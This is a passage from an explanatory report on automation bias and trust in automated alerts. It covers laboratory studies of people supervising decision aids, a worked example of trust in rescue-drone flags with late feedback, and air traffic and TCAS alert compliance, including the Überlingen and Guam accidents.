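Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios show that students have no general preference for computers, but they also removed most of the difficulty. The students had no other work, knew exactly how reliable each source was, and had just read that the sources disagreed.

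Two more scenarios showed a different preference. In one, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. They leaned towards the computer when only the computer showed overheating (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when only the gauges did (−0.38). They preferred whichever source indicated that the reactor should be shut down, especially if mistakenly keeping it running could release radioactivity. The other scenario, about a car that might be overheating, gave a similar result when it was safe to pull over.

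This may be sound judgement, though Skitka calls it a bias towards action. Suppose that overheating had a 50% chance beforehand, and that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports it while gauges that are right 90% of the time do not. If their errors are independent, the probability of overheating is 31%. If failing to shut down an overheating reactor is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the supervisor should shut down whenever that probability is above 4.8%, and so should follow the computer even though it is less reliable. If overheating were much less likely beforehand, the supervisor should not. A flag on a building also calls for a precaution, so a team may reasonably give it more weight than its accuracy alone would suggest.

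### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked while they worked. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could log every reading the students opened.

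Of the 56 students, 42 had an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Only seven of the 18 skipped readings they needed. The other 11 opened every reading necessary to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had puzzled them, while students who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it went through the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed.

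These 11 students might instead have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 88, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

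Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the actual flow was much lower. This resembles the pilots' false memories. The students may never have taken in the number, or they may have seen it and remembered it differently after accepting the diagnosis. The viewing times in the first experiment favour inattention, but both conclusions rest on small groups.

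### Passing responsibility to the machine

Aviation Today lists some social explanations that Skitka and colleagues considered. People often make less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as a teammate. They may also defer to it as an authority.

After the flying task, Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But students who had obeyed the aid might well describe their behaviour this way afterwards, whatever had caused it. They could also have deliberately left the monitoring to the aid because they thought it was good at the job, without feeling any less responsible.

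Another of her experiments compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. A second person should make it easier to spot the aid's mistakes, but might also make each person feel less responsible. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. The two effects might have cancelled out, or the second person, who also had multiplication problems to solve, might have followed the aid too. The pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

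The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence about attention. The two may also work together, since a person who thinks monitoring is the machine's job has less reason to look.

### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, bring these findings together in a model based on attention. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency (monitoring an automated system too little). Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, because in both cases people withdraw attention from the evidence that would show the system is wrong. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the system.

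Manzey and colleagues describe a process that can reinforce itself. When an aid gives good advice, the operator trusts it more and checks it less. Checking less saves effort and, because the aid is usually right, rarely has bad consequences, so the operator checks even less. A failure the operator notices has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. The more reliable the aid, the longer the operator may go without such a correction.

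This model explains well why students missed events when the aid was silent, why people check incompletely, and why they look without seeing. It can also explain why students showed no general preference for the computer in Skitka's written scenarios, since the scenarios gave them all the evidence. It accounts less well for the student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid. It also doesn't explain why people prefer the source that calls for action, a preference that seems to depend on the consequences they fear.

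Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Months of using a drone may not be enough to make a rescue team check more carefully.

### The role of other tasks

According to the same review, people become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. This suggests that someone with nothing else to do would monitor the automation properly. The chemical-plant experiments support the idea, because students checked fewer alarms when they also had to exchange coolant.

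David Lyell and Enrico Coiera disputed this view in a 2017 review of research on automation bias and the difficulty of checking. They found that the bias also occurs when people have only a single task, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, if the aid's output is complicated to verify. On their account, the bias depends on total mental load, which a difficult check can increase just as other tasks can.

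Some of Manzey and colleagues' results fit this account. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, students with an aid completed 98% of the necessary steps. When they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, they completed 91%. The drop was largest among students whose aid would also make the repair. However, all the students had two other tasks, so the experiment cannot show that difficulty alone makes people check less. A direct test would give people one task, vary only how hard it is to check the aid, and include a group without an aid.

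The answer affects which rescuers are prone to the bias. If the bias occurs only when people have competing tasks, an engineer who reviews one drone image at a time in a quiet office should be fairly safe from it. If a difficult check is enough to cause it, the same engineer may accept a wrong flag when verifying it requires comparing dozens of photographs.

### The evacuation robot

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues published an experiment in which a robot guided people during a staged emergency in a building. People followed it, including some who had just seen it guide them badly.

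Inattention does not easily explain this, because these people had seen the robot fail themselves. They may have given that failure too little weight under pressure, or they may have assumed that a robot placed there for emergencies had information they lacked. Because this was an experiment, they may also have trusted the organisers to keep them safe, and so treated the robot's directions as part of the organisers' instructions.

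Manzey and colleagues' second experiment had the opposite result. Of the 88 students, 44 received a wrong diagnosis at the very beginning, and only two of them followed another one later. Nine of the other 44, who had never seen the aid fail, followed a wrong diagnosis. Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. The engineering students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults themselves, so they had an alternative when they distrusted the aid. People who have to leave a building quickly may have little guidance except the robot. A rescue team in the street could be in either position, depending on whether anyone in it can assess a damaged building.

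### The objection that reliance is rational

People who follow a usually correct aid will sometimes make mistakes because of it. Researchers who look only at these mistakes judge people with hindsight. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, a student who obeyed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. That is better than the average of 84 for students without an aid and almost the same as the average for students with one.

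The same objection applies to the life-support experiment. Students with the aid diagnosed almost all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without it. Aided students still did better with the final fault included, getting about 18.6 of 19 right compared with about 17.3 for unaided students.

To show that people were biased, an experiment must establish that better evidence was available when they decided and that it was worth the effort of looking. Manzey and colleagues established in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. It is harder to show that checking them was worth the effort. Aided students took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the right repair, and presumably spent much of that time checking. A wrong order added at least a minute. If one diagnosis in 19 is wrong, a check that always catches the error saves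 about three seconds on average (60 ÷ 19), which is probably less than the check takes, so on time alone the students would have done well to skip it. They should still have checked if a wrong repair could endanger the crew, and the researchers had told them to check.

Two results are hard to explain as a sensible saving of effort. In the flying experiment, students with an aid steered no better than students without one, although their steering should have improved if they had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick. The 11 students who opened every necessary reading also gained nothing from the check. A rational operator might skip a check to save effort, but would have no reason to ignore the result after making one.

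It is less clear whether the pilots were wrong to act on the engine fire message alone. They were wrong by the standard they later gave in the questionnaire, but that standard may be the mistake, because an undetected fire may be so much worse than an unnecessary shutdown that acting on one message is reasonable. To settle this, the researchers would have needed to state the probability of a false message and how much harm each error would do.

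In a stronger test, operators would know how often the aid is right, the penalty for each error and how long a check takes. Researchers would then compare their choices with the best policy across all cases, including those in which the aid is right. The chemical-plant experiments came close to this design, and the students in them often checked more than the scoring justified, so people who have an aid do not always rely on it too much.

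### Trust in silence and distrust of flags

An operator can trust a system's flags too little while trusting its silence too much. The team has to respond to a flag, and if the building proves stable, they remember the wasted hour. Nothing prompts them to check an unflagged building, and if nobody inspects it, nobody learns that the drone missed something. The team may therefore come to doubt the flags while paying less attention to unflagged buildings. In the experiments described earlier, false alarms also made people trust silence less, but those students knew which errors to expect or learned after each trial whether they had been right.

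In the third of the three invented districts, a quarter of the flags are false and 7.7% of the unflagged buildings are dangerous. If entering a dangerous building is again 20 times as bad as taking an unneeded precaution, a team that heeds a random three-quarters of the flags has a loss of 1,890, compared with 120 if it heeded them all. If the team also enters every unflagged building without precautions, it loses another 800, compared with 480 if it took precautions at each one. Its members trust the drone too little when it flags a building and too much when it doesn't, but they might describe their overall trust as "moderate", which would hide both errors.

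## What do operators learn when flags are confirmed late, in part or never?

A rescue team may not get the prompt feedback that many students got in these experiments. Days may pass before an engineer inspects a flagged building, and a crew may prop it up or demolish it first. Buildings that the drone did not flag may never be inspected.

### What each kind of confirmation reveals

In the middle district of the earlier example, the drone surveys 1,000 buildings and flags 270. Ninety of these flags are true, and the drone misses ten other dangerous buildings. What the team can learn about the drone depends on what happens after the survey.

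| What happens after the survey | What the team can estimate | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer checks flagged buildings at once | The share of flags that are true (33%) | The number of misses, and so the sensitivity |
| An engineer checks flagged buildings days later | The same share, once enough results are in | The share of true flags until then, and the misses even afterwards |
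| A crew removes the danger before anyone inspects the building | Nothing about that flag | Whether it was a hit or a false alarm |
| Nobody checks the unflagged buildings | Nothing about the drone's silence | The misses, the sensitivity and the negative predictive value |

Even if an engineer checks all 270 flagged buildings at once, the team does not know how many of the other 730 are dangerous. If 100 of them are dangerous instead of ten, the false positive rate is 22% instead of 20%, but the sensitivity is 47% instead of 90%. Checking flags therefore gives the team a fair idea of the false positive rate, provided most unflagged buildings are safe, but almost no idea of the sensitivity.

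Delay can also mislead operators about how accurate the flags are. Engineers may visit the worst-looking buildings first. If 30 of the first 40 inspections find high risk, the flags seem to be 75% correct, even if only 60 of the remaining 230 are. As later results come in, the team may think the drone is getting worse, when the drop comes only from the order of inspections. An aftershock can damage a stable building before the engineer arrives, which makes a false alarm look correct.

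If a crew props up a leaning wall after a flag and it stays standing, either the props held it or it was never going to fall. People can count this as a false alarm or a rescue, depending on how much they already trust the flags. It is easier to check a flag when the crew simply stays out of the building, because an engineer can still inspect it unaltered. Teams rarely find out about dangers that were not flagged, so they will tend to underestimate how many there are.

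### Trust after single successes and failures

People do not give a computer's successes and failures equal weight, even when they learn the truth at once. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, people chose a picture, received a computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

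A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Trust rose more when the computer corrected a person's mistake than when it agreed with an answer that was already right. Despite the larger drops after wrong recommendations, trust ended up higher when the computer was more accurate, with ratings of 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of accuracy.

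If rescuers adjusted their trust by similar amounts, their trust in a drone whose flags are true one time in three would fall by about two points per flag on average. The decline would probably slow, since people's trust tends to settle as they get used to a system, according to research summarised in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Yet with the earlier figures for the two losses, the team should heed every one of these flags, because trust based on the number of errors is a poor guide to action when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

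*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a robot that delivered materials. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot succeeded and fell to 57.0 when it failed. Trust returned to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised.

Trust can also recover without an apology. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied 40 people using a self-steering car in a driving simulator. In one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell immediately but recovered fully over time, whether the failures came early or late in the drive. These drivers could see that the car was keeping to its lane again, but a team that stops using a drone after a failure has no later successes to observe.

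Trust also depends on how often failures occur. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success. Total losses of trust were still only 0.13 times total gains when the robot was 90% reliable, and 0.53 times even at 30% reliability. If 70% of events were failures, losses would be 3.5 times gains from these effects alone, so the simulated people presumably gained trust in other ways too. The simulation is weak evidence about how real people respond to flags.

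### Feedback on every decision

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether feedback helps people use an aid better. They asked 80 students to judge from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one.

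The students first worked alone and then with an aid that gave red and green cues. For half of them, 90% of the cues of each colour were right, so the aid was more accurate than the students. For the rest, 70% were right, so it was less accurate. Everyone practised with feedback, but in the 200 trials that followed, only half the students with each aid learned whether their decisions were right.

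Wiczorek and Meyer measured accuracy with *d′*, the distance between the two overlapping ranges of evidence in signal detection theory. The table converts their averages into the share of answers that a person who favours neither answer would get right.

| | Students alone | Aid alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate aid | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
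| Less accurate aid | 81% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Students with the better aid all completed 80 practice trials with the aid and feedback. Those who then worked without feedback did not do significantly better than students working alone, so early experience of a good aid was not enough to make them use it well. Those who kept getting feedback did almost as well as the aid, because they followed both its red and its green cues more closely. Feedback did not help the students with the worse aid, who should have ignored it.

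According to the paper's abstract, feedback also increased trust, but the detailed results show no significant effect on trust ratings. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have missed the change in behaviour. Students who trusted the aid more after practice relied more on its green cues (a correlation of 0.31), but confidence in their own ability predicted neither reliance nor compliance. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students followed some of the aid's advice even when it was poor, and used their own judgement even when the advice was better, because they saw the task as teamwork.

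### Cases that nobody resolves

In that experiment, people received feedback on every case, whether the cue was red or green. With selective feedback, people learn the truth about only some cases, usually those that someone flagged or acted on. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people performed no worse after learning from selective and biased feedback. Their participants reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task, rather than simply storing the outcomes they had seen. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) supports this account with three more experiments. When people receive no feedback on a case, they seem to remember it with the outcome they considered most likely.

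This may work well when people can guess most outcomes correctly, but it could mislead a team whose flags are true one time in three. Each flagged building is most likely to be found stable, so the team might remember every unresolved flag as a false alarm. Suppose an engineer has inspected 30 of the 270 flagged buildings and found ten of them high risk. If the team counts the other 240 as stable, it will think only 3.7% of the flags were true. This is below the 4.8% threshold for taking precautions, although the real figure, judging by the inspections, is about 33%.

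With the same habit, a team would remember the drone as right about every unflagged building that nobody checked. In the third district, the team could remember it as right about all 520 unflagged buildings, although 40 of them are dangerous.

People often fail to gather the evidence that would correct a false belief. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave about 300 people two bags containing the same mix of coloured balls. The researchers began with 12 draws from one bag and four from the other, which led people to think the contents differed. People then made 84 draws from whichever bag they liked, and lost points when they drew a ball of one particular colour. When 75% of the balls were that colour, the false belief disappeared. When only 25% were, people tended to keep drawing from the bag they thought was better, and at the end they still believed the bags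 differed by 7 percentage points on average.

The remaining error was small, and a parallel experiment with gains instead of losses found no lasting error. Still, a team that enters unflagged buildings is somewhat like the people who rarely lost points. Most of these buildings are safe, so the team has little reason to look for the unsafe ones.

### Rare dangers

People can also underestimate a rare danger because they have not seen enough cases. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the probabilities, while the others had to discover them by clicking on two buttons as often as they wished before making a choice that counted. In one problem, one option always lost three points, while the other had a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lost nothing. Of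 the students who read the probabilities, 36% chose the risky option, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

Students typically clicked only about 15 times in total before choosing. In this problem, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all of them chose the risky button, compared with only six of the other 13. Recent experience also mattered more. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with only 59% for the first half.

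Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that the difference comes from sampling error. Small samples usually contain too few rare events, so the students may have judged correctly from what they saw. If so, pooling the results of many rescue teams would solve much of the problem. If people also neglect rare events they have seen, they may need reminders of the probability as well.

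In the middle district, only one unflagged building in 73 is dangerous. If an engineer checked 50 of them for a team, the engineer would have about an even chance of finding no danger. The team could then easily conclude that the drone never misses a dangerous building.

### Outcome bias and near misses

People also rate the same decision as worse when it happens to end badly, a tendency called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. Yang and colleagues explain that experiments of this kind keep the probabilities the same, so only the outcome can account for a change in the ratings.

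Yang and colleagues found that outcomes affect trust too. When people had chosen the right picture and the computer recommended a wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points on average if they switched to its choice and were wrong. It fell by 3.7 points if they kept their own answer and were right, although the computer had made the same mistake.

Outcome bias makes it hard to learn from a decision to enter a flagged building. Suppose a high-risk building has a 2% chance of collapsing during an hour's search. In the middle district, a flagged building has a 33.3% probability of being high risk. If a team spends an hour inside and nothing happens, that probability falls only to 32.9%. A team that searched ten such buildings for an hour each would have a 94% chance of seeing no collapse. Its members might feel they had been right to ignore the flags, although they would have learned almost nothing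 about whether the flags were accurate.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, at least partly because of luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how people judge risk, argue that people can take a near miss as evidence of either safety or danger. If a staircase collapses ten minutes after a crew has left, crew members who think "we got out in time" may become bolder, while those who think "we were nearly killed" may become more careful.

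The crew's lucky timing does not change how accurate the drone was. Unless an aftershock damaged the staircase after the survey, the collapse shows that the building was already high risk. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that if the drone had not flagged it, people might forgive the miss more readily because nobody was hurt, even though such a miss is as much evidence about the drone's accuracy as a fatal one.

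### The first five flags

A sound drone can look worthless at first. In the middle district, its first five flagged buildings will all prove stable about 13% of the time, or (2/3)⁵. A worthless drone that flagged buildings at random would be right 10% of the time, the base rate, so its first five would all prove stable 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Five stable findings are about 4.5 times as likely with a worthless drone as with a sound one. A team that was 90% sure the drone was sound should then lower its odds from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, or 67%, which still makes the drone more likely to be sound than worthless.

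If the drone were worthless, the team should keep taking precautions at flagged buildings and start taking them at unflagged ones too. Every building in this district would still have a 10% probability of being dangerous, which is above the 4.8% threshold, and the lack of a flag would no longer be a reason to think a building safe.

A team that gives up on the drone after five false alarms may never discover that those alarms were bad luck. Vanlooy and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad first experience and so cannot correct their impression of it. A team whose first flags happen to be true will probably keep using the drone and find out how accurate it is.

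### Records of flags and findings

A team needs a record of every building the drone surveyed to tell whether poor results are due to chance or to a poor system. The record should include whether and when the drone flagged the building, the software version, what the team did, and the date and result of any inspection. Unresolved flags need their own category so that nobody counts them as false alarms. Before a crew props up or demolishes a building, someone should record its condition if they can do so safely. The record should also include the reason for each inspection, because buildings that engineers choose for their visible damage are not typical of all flagged buildings.

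Of 20 resolved flags in the middle district, six or seven should be true if the drone is sound and about two if it is worthless. If the team suspects the drone whenever three or fewer are true, it will wrongly suspect a sound drone 6% of the time and fail to suspect a worthless one 13% of the time. These figures again depend on the buildings being independent.

To estimate the misses, engineers also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged buildings. If they checked 73 of the 730 and found one that was dangerous, the best estimate would be ten misses in total and a sensitivity of 90%. But the same result would also fit about 50 misses and a sensitivity of only 64%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.8% of the unflagged buildings were dangerous, they would have to check about 60 and find none dangerous. Even then, some findings could be wrong, since a building that engineers declare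 usable may later collapse.

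## How do pilots and air traffic controllers respond to alerts?

Pilots and controllers work with alerts every day, and radar and flight recorders capture much of how they respond. These records help show whether the cry-wolf effect seen in laboratories also occurs with real aircraft.

### Conflict alerts at control centres

Air traffic controllers watch aircraft on radar and keep them a minimum distance apart. A conflict alert appears when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer than that. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close.

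Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to disregard alerts. These facilities also had no more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This differs from many of the laboratory results, probably because controllers do not depend on the alert. Watching traffic is their main job, and they can see the aircraft on the radar display themselves. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study had to watch for traffic while also doing a tracking task that resembled flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved.

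The two kinds of evidence may also conflict less than they seem to. About 53% of the controllers' alerts were true, and people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly when only 39% of alerts were true. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Nuisance alerts

A true alert can be useless if the controller already knows about the conflict. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study of how they normally respond. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared voice recordings with computer records for 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which alert controllers when an aircraft is too low.

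At centres that handle aircraft en route, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts or 91% of the altitude warnings. At facilities that handle aircraft near airports, they did not respond to 44% and 61%, respectively. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert about two-thirds of the time. Roughly a third of the conflict alerts were so short that either the controller must have already solved the problem or it must have gone away by itself.

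From these patterns, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of altitude warnings were nuisance alerts, which are valid under the software's rules but give the controller no useful information. Many nuisance alerts are not false, so these estimates are not comparable with the 47% found by Wickens and colleagues. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a follow-up paper from the same team, gave lower estimates that match the shares of alerts without a response.

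A controller who says nothing on the radio may have looked at the aircraft and judged them safe, or may have ignored the alert. FAA rules require controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay", so looking and then doing nothing can be correct. None of the unanswered alerts in the study led to an operational error, such as letting aircraft come too close, which suggests that controllers usually judged correctly. This evidence is limited because errors are rare and the study's percentages imply only about 375 to 540 unanswered alerts. If one in 200 such alerts led to an error, there would still be a 7% to 15% chance of finding none.

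Some systems give false alerts far more often. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. According to the paper, controllers may start to disregard alerts, especially if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms. By the rule for acting, responding is still worthwhile if a miss is more than about 157 times as bad as an unneeded response. Checking the radar takes seconds and a collision can kill hundreds of people, so controllers should keep checking even though they will almost never find a real conflict.

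Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts that become more noticeable as a situation becomes more urgent. They also proposed a "snooze" function, which would bring back a silenced alert if the situation met further criteria. More than a decade later, the FAA still had no handbook on designing alarms for air traffic systems or training people to use them, according to a report on research it carried out in 2019 and 2020.

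### Instructions to climb or descend

Controllers can usually check the radar before they act, but pilots have only seconds to respond when their aircraft's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend. TCAS works independently of controllers. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each one will be at its closest.

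If another aircraft is getting close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the aircraft and prepare. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit vertical speed, for example by climbing, descending or levelling off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew does not climb into the other's path. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

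When TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructs a pilot to climb or descend, the standard response is to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes TCAS as a last resort and calls an immediate and correct response essential.

### Measured compliance

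In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, studied whether pilots comply with resolution advisories in practice. They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, which covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,176 first resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

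A strict measure of compliance checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after a fixed time. An adjusted measure also accounted for how the aircraft was moving at the start, the five seconds allowed for a reaction, and how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

| Pilot response | Strict method, after 8 seconds | Strict method, after 12 seconds | Adjusted method, after 8 seconds | Adjusted method, after 12 seconds |
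|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The strict method can make a pilot who responds promptly appear to disobey the alert. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb at 1,500. If the pilot follows the standard, reacting after five seconds and pulling up at the required rate, the aircraft will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds after the alert. The strict method counts this as movement in the opposite direction, while the adjusted method counts it as correct.

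The adjusted figures are therefore a better guide to what pilots intended. They show that pilots rarely moved further in the wrong direction, but that four in ten did too little or nothing in the first eight seconds. Responses also varied widely by instruction. By the adjusted method, pilots correctly followed 62% to 69% of instructions to level off, but only 34% of instructions to descend and 29% to climb.

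Some of the correct responses may not have been responses to TCAS, because crews that were already climbing may have needed to change little or nothing. Of the 73 crews that were already climbing when they received a TCAS instruction to climb, 40% complied correctly. Only two of the 22 crews in level flight did, and 15 of those 22 made no measurable change.

It is also difficult to tell how much danger the weak responses caused. In close encounters where TCAS told a crew to descend, the two aircraft whose pilots did the opposite (by the strict method) passed an average of 60 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 407 feet for the four whose pilots complied. These samples are tiny, and FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol acknowledged its study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses reduce safety. To find out, researchers would also have to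 estimate how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

### Reasons for not complying

Radar does not show why a pilot failed to comply. A common explanation is that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and rely on what they see. In the United States, crews may disregard an advisory if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it, or if they believe following the advisory would be dangerous. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Above about 29,000 feet, only four of 28 instructions to climb met the strict standard after eight seconds.

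Pilots may also think an instruction to level off is unnecessary. TCAS typically issues one when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying at the next level, 1,000 feet away. The crew already plans to level off, but TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the aircraft are approaching each other. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a widely held view that pilots often wait until they reach their assigned altitude before responding.

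Earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%, according to the *TCAS RA Survey* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. The survey therefore asked pilots about the five years to 2017 and received 3,800 replies from 90 countries. Their answers suggested that pilots failed to follow about 11% of advisories, far below the rate of incorrect responses found in radar data. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a pilot who responded too gently may sincerely remember complying.

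Gaps in training are another possible cause. SKYbrary reports that about 5% of the pilots who had been involved in a failure to follow an advisory said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered some of the more demanding manoeuvres, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

A pilot may fully believe a TCAS advisory and still fly the manoeuvre too gently, so a weak response does not prove distrust. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly, which should benefit pilots who are willing to comply but do so badly. It offers another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, which should help if unnecessary advisories are the problem.

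### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

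Germany's accident investigators established this sequence from the recorders and published their report in 2004. They found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS. The cockpit recording shows that the crew discussed the instruction to climb, so they were aware of it. It is less certain how much unclear rules, inadequate training or the habit of obeying controllers contributed to their decision.

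In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The rule matters because the two aircraft receive coordinated advisories, and the other crew is probably already carrying out its half of the manoeuvre. A crew that follows the controller instead can put both aircraft on the same path, even if it had good reason to trust the controller more.

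### The silenced warning at Guam

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the report by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a ground-based warning system that should have alerted controllers that the aircraft was too low. The FAA had disabled almost all of the system because of nuisance alarms.

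The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the airport's radar. In February 1995, the FAA introduced software that suppressed all warnings within 54 miles, leaving only a ring one mile wide. FAA representatives described this as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms, but the agency could not explain its specific reasons to investigators. FAA evaluators mentioned the change in 1995 but did not require anyone to correct it, and their 1997 evaluation did not mention it.

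The NTSB and FAA staff simulated the flight with the original settings and found that a warning would have sounded 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the warning would probably have alerted the approach controller, and that there would have been enough time for him to tell the airport tower, for the tower to tell the crew, and for the crew to avoid the hill. It listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor and gave the probable cause as the captain's poorly prepared and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it effectively.

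The simulation showed that the warning would have sounded, but whether it would have saved the aircraft is a matter of judgement. The controller had stopped monitoring the flight and apparently did not notice a visual warning that another system displayed six seconds before the crash. The captain did not react properly to a callout from the aircraft's ground proximity system or to the first officer's call to abandon the landing, according to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

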